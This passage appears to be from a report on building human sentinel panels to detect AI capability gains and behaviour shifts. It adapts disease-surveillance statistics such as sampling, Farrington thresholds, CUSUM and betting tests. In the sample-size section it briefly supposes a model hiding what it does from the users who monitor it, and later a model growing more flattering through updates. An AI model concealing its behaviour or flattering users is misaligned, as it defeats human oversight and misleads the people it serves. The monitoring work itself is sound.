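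In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012) designed a network for Texas by repeatedly adding whichever provider would most improve an estimate of statewide hospital admissions for influenza and pneumonia, instead of aiming for coverage. Only two of the first ten providers chosen were in major population centres. Influenza rises and falls in San Antonio, Austin and Dallas at about the same time, so data from a second city adds little to data from the first. For nearly every network size, providers chosen this way predicted 2008 admissions better than those chosen by coverage, by population density or at random.

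Scarpino and colleagues also let the program choose Google Flu Trends, an estimate of influenza based on internet searches, as if it were another provider. The program picked it first and then placed the human providers in different, non-urban areas. The closest AI equivalent of Google Flu Trends is monitoring public posts. Since software developers post so much about their agents, another hundred developers on a panel might add less information than twenty nurses or teachers who never post.

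A new AI network could not use the Texas method at first, because the method needs years of past reports. Even with 222 weeks of data, predictions stopped improving at around 100 providers, when the program had begun to fit chance patterns. More fundamentally, Scarpino and colleagues trained their network on ordinary influenza and warn that it might miss a new pandemic strain or other rare event. They cite a study from Beijing in which large hospitals gave the best information on seasonal influenza, but smaller provincial ones were more useful for monitoring H5N1 bird flu. An AI panel tuned to detect the last three faults in Claude Code could likewise miss the next one.

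### Do well-connected people give earlier warning?

People with many contacts tend to catch an infection sooner, and there is a cheap way to find them. Choose people at random, ask each to name some friends, and watch the friends. Someone with 30 friends is three times as likely to be named as someone with 10, so the friends will on average be better connected than the people who named them. If the average person has μ friends and the variance of that number is σ², then the friends have on average

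μ + σ²/μ

friends. With an average of 10 and a variance of 100, for example, the friends average 20.

In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) tested friends as sentinels during the 2009 influenza pandemic. From 1 September to 31 December, they followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates and 425 students whom those undergraduates had named as friends. Based on diagnoses by the university's health service, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6). The difference was statistically detectable on day 16, 46 days before diagnoses peaked.

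When the students reported their own symptoms in surveys twice a week, the lead shrank to 3.2 days. An AI panel would also depend on its members' own reports, so 3.2 days may be the better guide. Students who rated themselves as popular did not fall ill detectably earlier, which suggests choosing panel members whose colleagues identify them as early adopters rather than people who describe themselves that way.

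The method works only for things that pass from person to person. In *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014) point out that when everyone hears news from the same broadcast, a central position in a network gives no advantage. From 2009 Twitter data covering 40 million users, they drew five random samples of 50,000 users and matched each with an equal number of accounts that the sampled users followed. Across 32 popular hashtags, the followed accounts used the hashtag 7.1 days earlier on average and were later for only two.

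Part of that lead came from the followed accounts simply tweeting more. They sent 154 tweets each over six months, compared with 55 for the random users, so they had more chances to use any hashtag early. To separate this effect from contagion, Garcia-Herranz and colleagues took 24 new hashtags and randomly shuffled the times of the tweets, which preserved each user's level of activity but removed any spread from one user to another. For about 65% of the hashtags, the real lead was outside the range that the shuffled data produced.

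A model update reaches all users at once, so having more online friends doesn't get a user the update any sooner. Heavy users still tend to encounter new behaviours earlier because they have more conversations. If a new behaviour appears once in 1,000 conversations, someone who has 100 conversations a week will encounter it after about ten weeks on average, and someone who has five a week after nearly four years.

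Prompting techniques spread from person to person. To find members who hear of them early, a network could ask a random group of users who they learn new ways of working with AI from, then recruit the people they name.

Keeping both groups would also help explain an alarm. The model has probably changed if the random users and the people they named start reporting a new ability on the same day, but a technique is probably spreading if the named people report it a week earlier. A staged release could produce the same gap if the better-connected users get access first, so the organisers would have to record which version each member had.

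### Heavy users and lead users

The economist Eric von Hippel called the people who discover new uses for a product "lead users." In 1986 he defined them as people who have needs months or years before most of the market does, and who expect to benefit greatly from a solution. They therefore attempt things the product can't yet do well, and have a reason to keep trying.

Slatton, who tried chess again on the day a new model came out, fits this description better than that of a heavy user. Someone who spends 40 hours a week having a model write the same type of report may never notice a gain, because the old model could already do the job. Organisers could ask applicants to describe two tasks they badly want done but current models fail at. Members could then retry those tasks after each release, which would also give the network a record of earlier failures.

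Heavy users are very different from typical users. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. Heavy users therefore give the model harder tasks as well as more of them. OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as much as the typical Plus user. By contrast, 14% of the people who use ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month have never used a reasoning model, and 19% have never used data analysis. These people could completely miss a gain in the ability they haven't used.

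The gap between the heaviest-using firms and typical ones is growing quickly. According to *From assistance to execution* (2026), the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by intensity of use produced 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. Agents write a great deal, so some of the increase may be longer output rather than more useful work. Even so, someone who counted as a heavy user in January could be close to average by the summer, so a network would have to check its members' use against current figures every few months.

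Some of the best candidates may be in professions that have only recently taken up agents. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly business users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal users started from a much smaller base, and many are probably light users by an engineer's standards, but they are the people most likely to notice when an agent can first do a particular piece of legal work. Seniority is a poor guide for choosing sentinels. OpenAI found that six months after firms adopted ChatGPT, their early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than their executives.

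Experience also affects what a user can get out of a model. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-standing users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. Their success rate is about four percentage points higher after allowing for the type of task, the model and the user's country, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. This figure is an uncertain estimate of how much people learn, because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and because people who had poor results may have given up, which would raise the success rate among those who stayed.

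Whatever the exact size of the advantage, an early-warning panel should include some beginners. Few people can misuse a model if only experts can get dangerous help from it, but many more could if beginners start to succeed at harmless tasks that call for the same skills. A panel made up only of experts would detect the first stage but miss the second, which may be more dangerous.

### The users who complain are different again

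Sampling users in proportion to what they do with a model can leave out the people who care most about a change. Companionship and emotional topics, for example, make up a much smaller share of use than of complaints. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in an OpenAI study. These topics featured in nearly a third of the complaints that Dai and colleagues examined after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025.

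Dai and colleagues looked at the 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT in the week after the launch. Of these, 1,332 expressed hatred of a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o, or complained of lost conversations. Among these complaints, 164 also mentioned therapy or companionship. When the researchers looked more closely at the objections and the lost conversations, they found another 242 that involved emotional ties, such as grief for a companion. The total is 406, or 30.5% of the complaints, which they treat as a minimum.

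The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that emotional users are 16 times as likely to complain. The 1.9% is a share of messages from ordinary accounts, while the other figure is a share of posts on a forum whose members are younger, more often male and better educated than the public. Someone who mainly asks about work but likes the model's manner adds almost nothing to the 1.9%, but might still have written one of the 406 posts. The week also began with the removal of the model these users were attached to. Another event, such as a fault in programming, would have brought out different people.

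Even allowing for those reservations, a panel of 500 recruited in proportion to messages would include only about ten people who use ChatGPT mainly for emotional support or company. These people seem unusually quick to notice a change in a model's manner. Over the three years of the study, 6.6% of posts about companionship also mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts. Only 1.0% of posts about therapy did, so a panel would need separate places for these two uses, even though they are closely related.

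### Designing a mixed panel

Stratified sampling can combine early warning with fair estimates. The organisers divide users into groups, called strata, recruit a disproportionate number from the groups most likely to notice a dangerous gain, and correct for this when they make estimates about all users.

| Way of dividing users | Examples of groups | Why it matters | Public figures to compare with |
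|---|---|---|---|
| Task domain | Programming, law, medicine, companionship | Each group sees different abilities and faults | OpenAI's shares of messages by purpose |
| Product | Chat, coding agents, direct access through an API | Some faults affect only one product | Partial |
| Language | The language a person uses most | A change may be visible in only one language | OpenAI's trends in users by main language |
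| Skill | Beginners, experienced users, specialists | Shows who can make use of a gain | Little beyond how long people have used a product |

The product column has the largest gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and leaves out Codex and the business and education products. Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers in June 2026. A panel matched to the consumer figures would therefore miss much of the work in which an agent can take actions such as deleting a database.

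OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user to the language that appears in the largest share of their messages. An organiser who wants to use those figures must classify panel members the same way. Otherwise, someone who writes code requests in English and everything else in Portuguese might be counted under one language on the panel and another in the statistics.

Six domains, three products, five languages and three levels of skill would make 270 combinations, so a panel of 500 would average fewer than two members for each. Setting a minimum for each group separately is more practical, such as 50 people who mainly use a model for companionship and 100 who mainly write in a language other than English. The organisers should also leave some places for people whose work fits no category, because they could not list every task. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai make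 up only 19% of use.

The correction for over-recruited groups is called weighting. Suppose that a panel of 500 has 50 members who mainly seek company, a group that makes up 1.9% of the relevant population. After an update, 20 of those 50 report a change in the model's manner, as do nine of the other 450. The raw share is 29 out of 500, or 5.8%. The weighted estimate for all users is

0.019 × 40% + 0.981 × 2% = 2.7%.

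The raw figure is about twice as high as it should be, but the jump to 40% within one group is easy to see. A proportionate panel would probably have produced about four reports from its ten members in that group, which an analyst could easily overlook. For estimates about all users, the extra recruitment reduces precision only slightly, making this panel of 500 about as good as a simple random sample of 466.

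Weighting by the number of users shows how many people a change affects, while weighting by messages or agents' working hours shows how often it occurs. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no sentinels, or one whose sentinels differ from the people they stand for. Fifty volunteers willing to share their conversations with an AI companion, for example, may be very different from people who would never do so.

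Analysts can adjust the sentinels' weights to match the known shares of users by domain, then by language, then by skill, and repeat the cycle until all three match. This procedure, called raking, needs only the total for each group, which is the kind of figure developers publish. It does not guarantee the right shares for combinations of groups, such as beginners who use coding agents in Hindi.

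### Rotation and replacement

With a permanent panel, a network can compare the same people before and after an update, but the members grow more skilled, settle into habits and slowly become less like new users. A network could instead replace one-twelfth of its members each month, so that each served for a year and eleven-twelfths of the panel stayed the same from one month to the next. New members should join a few weeks before an expected release if possible, because a member who arrives on launch day has no experience of the old model to compare with the new one.

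Organisers should replace each person who leaves with someone from the same group, so they need a waiting list for each group. If they accept the next volunteer instead, the panel will come to over-represent the people who volunteer most readily. The people who leave also differ from those who stay, as Anthropic's cancelled subscriptions and METR's reluctant developers have shown. A short interview with each departing member would help to establish whether they left because of the model, the workload or the pay.

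A network has to enrol many more people than it needs to hear from. About 26% of the general practitioners in the French network report in an average week. At that rate, a network would have to enrol about 1,900 people to hear from 500 each week. Response rates can be much higher if the form is quick to fill in. In Christakis and Fowler's Harvard study, 90% of the students missed no more than two of the twice-weekly surveys.

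### How many members would it take?

For rare behaviour, the necessary size follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the behaviour occurs in a given conversation, and r the chance that a member who encounters it notices and reports it. Each conversation then produces a report with probability pr, and fails to produce one with probability 1 − pr. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − pr)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

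1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

A panel of 500 members who each have 40 conversations a week would cover 20,000 conversations a week (n). If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations and members report one case in five, the chance that any one conversation leads to a report (pr) is 0.000002. The chance of a report in any week is then about 4%, and the panel would wait about 25 weeks on average for its first report.

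For a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once, (1 − pr)ⁿ must be 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/(pr). That is about 1.5 million conversations, or 37,500 members for a result within a week. A behaviour ten times rarer would require ten times as many conversations.

| Behaviour occurs once in | Weekly chance of a report from 500 members | Members needed for a 95% weekly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 98% | 375 |
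| 10,000 | 33% | 3,750 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 37,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 375,000 |

A few hundred members are therefore enough to detect behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but far too few for behaviour a hundred times rarer. These figures apply to what a model does unprompted during ordinary work. When a dangerous ability appears only if someone asks for it, the number of members who would attempt the right task matters more, which is the reason to recruit specialists.

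Public health has a volunteer panel of nearly the required size. *Insights From Flutracking* (Dalton, Carlson and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian survey of influenza symptoms that grew from 400 participants in 2006 to more than 26,000 a week in 2016. Under the same assumptions, an AI network with 26,000 members would have about a seven-in-eight chance of catching the one-in-100,000 behaviour in a given week. But Flutracking took ten years to reach that size, and its survey takes less than ten seconds, which is too little time for a member to find and check an agent's transcript.

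A small panel can also make up for its size by running longer, because n is the total number of conversations, whenever they take place. A panel of 3,750 would reach 1.5 million conversations in ten weeks, and a panel of 500 would take about 75 weeks. Ten weeks might be acceptable for detecting a slow change in a model's manner, but by then the developer might already have fixed a fault like those in Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

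Raising r may be easier than recruiting more members. The value of one in five is an assumption, and the true figure must vary with the behaviour. If software searched members' logs for known signs of trouble and raised r to 0.8, about 9,400 members would be enough instead of 37,500. If a model hid what it was doing and members noticed only one case in 100, the network would need about 750,000 members, so recruiting more people to spot concealed behaviour without such software is close to hopeless.

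The formula also assumes the behaviour is equally likely in every conversation, which is rarely true. Suppose only one user in 1,000 works in a way that triggers it, perhaps by letting several agents share one set of passwords, and it occurs in one in 100 of those users' conversations. The average across all users is still one conversation in 100,000. But a random panel of 500 users has only a 39% chance of including at least one who triggers the behaviour, and a panel that includes none will never see it, however long it runs.

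Rotation helps with this problem. A panel that replaces one-twelfth of its members each month will have included about 1,500 people after two years, and the chance that at least one of them works in the triggering way rises to 78%. Recruiting the right people helps far more, because fifty members who all work in that way would have a 98% chance of producing a report in a single week, a better chance than 37,500 people chosen at random would have. But the organisers would have to guess which way of working will matter, and if they guessed wrong, those fifty would see nothing. It would be sensible to spread the specialist places over many kinds of demanding work and keep a core of randomly chosen members in case all the guesses were wrong.

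Some research suggests that a small sample can reveal more about rare behaviour than the formula allows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a specified bad response to each prompt in a limited set, even when the probability was too small to show up in ordinary testing. The highest probability in a set tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. By extending that pattern, they could forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

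If the pattern held for members' prompts, the 20,000 conversations that 500 people have in a week could be used to forecast how often a behaviour would occur in as many as 20 million, even if no member had encountered it. The method needs a definition of the response to look for, enough access to the model to estimate small probabilities, and prompts that resemble real use. Members could supply those prompts if they agreed to share them. They could also supply new definitions by describing unforeseen behaviours they encounter, and testers could then estimate how often other users would encounter them.

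## How is normal established, and when should an alarm sound?

Panel members will send in some odd reports every week even if the model has not changed, because they try new things, misread answers and have bad days. The organisers need to know how many odd reports are normal before they can say there are too many. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues, 2023) describes how methods for detecting disease outbreaks share two steps, in which analysts estimate how many cases to expect in a week and then compare that estimate with the number recorded.

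A reproducible demonstration of a dangerous ability should go straight to a confirmatory test, however few users have reported it. The number of reports matters for detecting shifts in behaviour, and gains in which a model starts to do reliably what it used to do only occasionally.

### What should a network count?

A network could record several different numbers each week.

| Indicator | Weekly number | Best at detecting |
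|---|---|---|
| Free reports | Reports of each type, such as "ignored an instruction" | Behaviour shifts, including unforeseen ones |
| Fixed personal tasks | Tasks passed, out of those tried | Capability gains |
| Surprise ratings | Members who give 8 or more out of 10 for something the model managed | Capability gains for which nobody wrote a task |
| Tasks completed unaided | Share of ordinary tasks that needed no correction | Sudden faults |

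Members describe anything unusual in their own words in free reports, so somebody has to sort the reports into categories before counting them. The sorting can matter more than the statistics. When Dai and colleagues ran their r/ChatGPT monitor with categories learned from posts up to March 2023, it never raised an alarm about the growth in posts about therapy, even when it tracked nothing else. With categories learned from posts up to April 2024, it raised one in October 2024. A network should therefore update its categories from time to time and re-sort the old reports to match, so that the baseline and the new counts measure the same things.

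The best tests for capability gains are tasks that members picked because current models fail them, each with a written rule for what counts as success. Suppose that 500 members each retry two of these tasks after a release, and that the old model would have passed 3% of them by luck. The network would expect about 30 passes out of 1,000, give or take about five. A new model that could do 6% of the tasks would produce about 60 passes, far outside normal variation, although nearly nine in ten members would still see it fail both of their tasks. Fixed tasks can also track changes in a model's manner. For example, a member could submit the same mediocre short story every month and record whether the model praises it.

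Surprise ratings would cover gains that nobody had thought to test. But people soon get used to what first impressed them, so a steady run of improvements may cause no more surprise than a single one.

The share of tasks completed unaided is closest to what members care about, and software could log it without asking them anything. But it measures slow gains poorly, because people hand over harder work as a model improves. Someone who corrects one answer in five in January may still be correcting one in five in June, on much harder tasks. Most people's work changes little over a few days, so a sudden fall in the share is good evidence of a fault.

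### A threshold for one kind of report, and for fifty

Suppose that members send in an average of 10 reports a week of a certain type, and that the reports are independent of one another. The weekly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports is

10ᵏ e⁻¹⁰ / k!

and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. If the organisers sound an alarm at 19 or more reports, chance alone will set it off in 0.72% of quiet weeks, or about once in two years and eight months. If the true average doubles to 20, the alarm will sound in about 62% of weeks.

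That is a good alarm for a single type of report. But a network that follows 50 types, each with the same average and threshold, would produce 50 × 0.0072 = 0.36 false alarms a week on average, or about one every three weeks.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 50 types at 0.72% a week, the chance for each type can be at most 0.0144%. The lowest threshold that meets this limit is 24.

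| Alarm at | False alarms for one type | False alarms across 50 types | Weeks in which a doubling sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 reports | 0.72% of weeks | One every 3 weeks | 62% |
| 20 | 0.35% | One every 6 weeks | 53% |
| 22 | 0.07% | One every 29 weeks | 36% |
| 24 | 0.012% | One every 3 years | 21% |

The corrected threshold would still catch a tripling to 30 in 89% of weeks, but it is much worse at catching a doubling. A network therefore has good reason to follow ten important types rather than 50 possibly important ones.

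### Allowing for seasons and trends

The example assumes a constant average, which few diseases have. In 1963 Serfling dealt with this problem for weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 108 American cities. His method fits a curve with a level, a straight-line trend and a yearly wave:

expected count in week t = μ + αt + β sin(2πt/52) + γ cos(2πt/52)

Analysts choose a period of past data and remove the epidemics from it, for instance by dropping the highest 15% of values. They fit a curve to the rest and set the alarm threshold some distance above it. Zareie and colleagues point out that analysts must judge how much to remove, and that the method assumes normally distributed errors, an assumption that is often wrong for case counts.

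CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes a related modern method, which the agency applies to the share of deaths that involve pneumonia or influenza. The epidemic threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the seasonal curve, so about 5% of ordinary weeks will cross it if the errors are normally distributed. CDC fits the curve to data from October 2018 to the end of February 2020 and from the three consecutive seasons beginning in autumn 2022, leaving out the worst of the pandemic.

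Influenza arrives every winter but not on the same date, and the Moving Epidemic Method allows for this by lining up past seasons according to when each epidemic began. Ontas (2026), in *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*, applied it to ten seasons of swabs from the country's sentinel doctors. The method first finds the epidemic in each season, by adding weeks to it until another week would contribute too little to the season's total. It then collects quiet weeks from before the epidemics, three per season in this case, and sets

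threshold = mean of the 30 quiet weeks + 1.645 × their standard deviation.

For Türkiye this came to 10.59% of swabs testing positive. The method also uses the peak weeks of past epidemics to grade the intensity of new ones, with 43% positive counting as medium, 61% as high and 71% as very high. When Ontas tested each season against thresholds calculated from the other nine, the method flagged 77% of epidemic weeks and correctly did not flag 88% of the rest. The method needs exactly one epidemic wave per season, and Ontas had to exclude two pandemic winters.

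A health agency that watches hundreds of organisms cannot tune a curve for each. The Farrington method, published in 1996 and now common in European public health institutes, runs on all of them with the same settings. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, set out its steps. For a week in mid-March, the original version takes the counts from the surrounding weeks in previous years. Three weeks either side over five years would give 35 counts. To these it fits

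log μₜ = α + βt, with variance φμₜ

where μₜ is the expected count and φ measures how much more the counts vary than a Poisson distribution allows. It then gives less weight to weeks that look like old outbreaks, fits the line again and predicts the current week. In one common version, the alarm threshold is

U = μ̂ × [1 + ⅔ z √(τ/μ̂)]^(3/2)

where μ̂ is the predicted count, z is 2.58 for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and τ is φ plus an allowance for uncertainty in the prediction. The powers correct for the lopsided shape of the distribution of small counts.

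If the predicted count is 10, the prediction has no uncertainty and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, U is 19.2, so the alarm sounds at 20 reports. If the variance is twice as large (φ = 2), U rises to 23.5 and the alarm sounds at 24. Counts of AI reports will probably vary more than under a Poisson distribution, because one member who describes a fault in a shared chat will prompt others to report it. A network can reduce this effect by keeping members' reports private until each week's form closes.

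Analysts also calculate an exceedance score, (y − μ̂)/(U − μ̂), where y is the week's actual count. A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes how the system ranks flagged diseases by score so that investigators can start with the highest. A similar ranking would help a network with 50 report types and two analysts decide which alarms to investigate first.

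A later version of the method adjusts for season and uses every week of the past five years except the most recent 26. It leaves those out because the early weeks of an outbreak would otherwise enter the baseline and raise the threshold meant to detect it.

A new network would have no such history. The simplest method that Salmon and colleagues describe, C1, needs only the previous seven counts, and raises an alarm when the latest count is too many standard deviations above their mean. They ran it on German cases of *Salmonella* Newport during an outbreak in 2011. It detected the outbreak, but the high counts then entered the baseline and raised the threshold so much that, for some weeks, the method would have missed a smaller outbreak.

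### Adding up evidence over several weeks

A weekly threshold applies to each week separately. Three weeks in a row with 17 reports each would not trigger an alarm set at 19, even though such a run is much less likely by chance than a single week of 19.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each week the analysts work out how likely the count would be if a specified change had happened, divide that by how likely it would be if nothing had changed, and add the logarithm of the result to the score:

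Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(yₜ)/f₀(yₜ)])

Here f₁ is the probability of the count yₜ after the change, and f₀ is its probability before the change. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet spell does not delay a later alarm.

For a doubling from 10 reports a week to 20, the logarithm is 0.693yₜ − 10, so counts of 15 or more raise the score and lower counts reduce it. When Salmon and colleagues looked for a doubling of *Salmonella* Newport, they set the alarm at a score of 4, which kept the chance of a false alarm below 10% a year. With the same setting here, each week of 17 reports adds 1.78, so the alarm sounds in the third such week, or after a single week of 21 reports.

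The chart would catch a doubling within two weeks 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the weekly threshold of 19. But it would give a false alarm only about once in seven years, while the threshold would give one more than once every three years. Analysts have to choose in advance the size of change they want to detect, though simulations cited by Salmon and colleagues suggest the chart also works reasonably well for other sizes.

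England's health authorities used a simpler rule for sustained increases during the COVID-19 pandemic, described in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025). The rule gave a local area a red rating if its cases exceeded the alarm threshold on two of the last 14 days, or were merely above the expected number on 12 of the 14. If each day were independent and equally likely to fall above or below expectation, the second condition would be met by chance only 0.65% of the time.

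### Tests that analysts can check after every report

A serious change might produce 20 reports in one morning, and waiting until the end of the week to count them would delay the alarm. But ordinary significance tests do not allow continual checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the analyst looks once, at a time fixed beforehand. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm, and an analyst who checks after every report will eventually get one by luck.

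An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the analyst looks. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to reports from the public to detect whether a system is harming any group of people more than others. The administrator knows each group's share of the population and tracks its share of the reports. The alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population.

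Over-representation among reports could mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that it reports more readily. The two multiply:

(share of reports ÷ share of population) = relative risk × relative readiness to report

A group's relative risk is how often its members meet the problem, compared with the whole population. Its relative readiness is how many reports they send per problem, compared with the same population. Let β be the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If the group's relative readiness is at most b, its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if β is at least 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25%, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members meet the problem at least 40% more often than average.

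The result depends heavily on b, which cannot be estimated from the reports. If the group might report twice as readily as others, the bound falls to 0.875 and the alarm is no evidence of extra harm. The organisers of a recruited panel can estimate b directly by searching some members' logs for problems they did not report, which gives a panel an advantage over an open reporting channel.

Dai and colleagues recommend a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on each new report coming from the group. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

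1 + λ(x − βm)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not, m is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. If the group's true share of reports is exactly βm, the bets are fair. In a fair game the chance of ever turning £1 into £k is at most 1/k, so an alarm at £10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false. For 20 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm to £200.

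In the panel of 500, 50 members mainly use a model for companionship, and they sent 20 of the 29 reports after an update. They make up 10% of the panel, so with β = 1.75 the test checks whether they send more than 17.5% of the reports. At the largest stake, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.825, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. After all 29 reports, the gambler has nearly £30,000. If the two kinds of report were spread evenly through the sequence, the money would pass £200 after about 15 reports. The version Dai and colleagues use starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as reports come in, so it would take somewhat longer. The calculation also treats the reports as independent, so the organisers should count each member only once.

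Dai and colleagues tried the method on real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. A stricter test, with β = 3, still flagged the men by 5 April. But the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would have had to pick it out from all the other reported side effects.

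Their second trial used 183,000 mortgage applications that three large American lenders had turned down. Nobody had reported these refusals as unfair, so the researchers simulated the reports. They tested 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for high refusal rates among applicants with healthy finances. If every refused applicant sent a report, the betting test needed an average of 519 reports at β = 1.2 and 9,977 at β = 1.8. The first group it flagged at β = 1.2 had a true relative risk of 1.65 on average. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it, which this kind of test permits.

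They also tried a quicker test that relies on an approximation. In one version of the simulation, applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain. At β = 1.6, the quicker test stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05, almost the same as everyone else's. Under the same conditions, the betting test took 1,688 reports and flagged groups with a relative risk of 1.71. If the people most likely to complain about an AI model are often not those with the most serious problems, a network using the quicker test could also flag groups with little extra risk.

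### Why an AI baseline drifts

Most of these methods assume that past data show what an ordinary week looks like. Influenza returns every winter, so analysts can compare this January with earlier ones. AI models have no comparable seasonal pattern. In their study of r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues counted twelve major OpenAI model releases in three years, or about one every 13 weeks, on no fixed schedule. A baseline that restarted at each release would grow to only about 13 weeks on average, compared with five years for the Farrington method.

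A short baseline raises the alarm threshold. If a network has only eight weeks of data, averaging 10 reports a week, and fits a trend to them, its prediction for the ninth week is quite uncertain. The Farrington formula accounts for that uncertainty by raising the threshold from 20 reports to 22, which lowers the chance of catching a doubling in a given week from 53% to 36%.

The members also change. They get better at prompting, so the share of tasks completed unaided may rise even if the model stays the same. They also come to expect more and start reporting failures they would once have ignored. If these extra reports raise the average of 10 a week by 10% a month, it will reach 13.3 after three months. An alarm still set at 19 reports will then sound falsely in 8% of weeks, more than eleven times as often as before.

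Fitting a trend removes these false alarms, but it can also hide a real change that happens slowly. If a developer's small updates make a model 10% more flattering every month, reports will rise just as they would if users were growing impatient, and the rise will become part of the trend. An alarm for slow changes needs a fixed reference point, such as the rate of reports in the first month after a release, as well as the moving baseline.

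Publicity can raise the number of reports much faster. In the week after the launch of GPT-5, r/ChatGPT averaged 700 posts a day, compared with 125 over the three years. If a panel's reports rose in the same proportion, a type with 10 reports in a normal week would have 56, and every one of 50 alarms would sound. In a milder case in Germany in 2011, reports of *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, rose during a frightening outbreak of a different bacterium, *E. coli*. Salmon and colleagues attribute the rise to greater awareness and more testing, but the reporting system recorded only positive results, so nobody could adjust for the number of tests.

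But knowing the amount of testing does not always solve the problem. When Simms and colleagues adapted the Farrington method for England's 316 local authorities, they at first divided cases by tests. In March 2021 schools began testing pupils regularly, so the number of tests rose sharply and the share of positive results fell. When testing dropped back about a week later, the share rose again, and more areas went red although cases had not risen in the same way. The team then switched to using the number of cases alone.

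A network that divided reports by conversations could make the same error around a launch. If members spent the first weekend having hundreds of trivial conversations with a new model, the report rate would look low, then seem to jump when they returned to ordinary work. Organisers could avoid this by counting only conversations about members' usual work, or by calculating a separate rate for each kind of task.

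### Keeping the comparison fair

Disease surveillance offers partial remedies for some of these problems. England's daily system shortened its baseline from five years to 42 days because testing policy and the epidemic were changing too quickly for older data to help. It left out the latest 14 days so that a new surge could not raise the threshold used to detect it. Simms and colleagues could not measure the system's sensitivity or specificity because nobody knew exactly when and where true increases had occurred. An AI network would have the same difficulty, but could partly get round it by inserting invented reports into a copy of its data and checking how soon the alarm sounded.

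CDC has a method that would suit a panel with changing membership. Its outpatient network covers about 4,000 providers, but the set that reports changes from week to week. For its map of influenza activity, CDC therefore recalculates each area's baseline weekly from the normal rates of the providers that reported. A provider without enough history gets the typical rate for its type of practice. A network of heavy users could likewise give each new member the typical rate for their group, such as beginners or programmers, until it knew the member's own rate. The expected total would then rise in a week when the members who report most came back from holiday.

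Fixed tasks remove the effect of members giving a model harder work over time. They work best if members also fix the prompt, since members' growing skill with the model can otherwise raise the score. But a fixed prompt can miss a gain that only a new technique would reveal, so members might run each task twice, once with the old prompt and once in whatever way they now think best. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, its score can barely rise, so members have to add harder tasks early enough for the old and new sets to overlap for a few weeks before then.

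Members can make a more direct comparison if the developer keeps a fixed version of the model available, called a pinned model. They give the same prompt to the current model and the pinned one on the same day. If members have become more skilled or raised their standards, both models' results change, but the difference between them changes much less.

The comparison is fairer still if members do not know which model wrote which answer. Suppose software shows 500 members one pair of answers each, unlabelled and in random order, and the pinned version is the one the developer released at the start of the baseline. If the product has not changed, members should pick the current model's answer about half the time, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. An alarm set at 57% would sound falsely about once in 1,000 trials. With 2,000 pairs, the network could lower the threshold to 53.5%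 with a similar false-alarm rate. Publicity about the new model would have little effect, because members could not tell which answer was its work unless they recognised its style.

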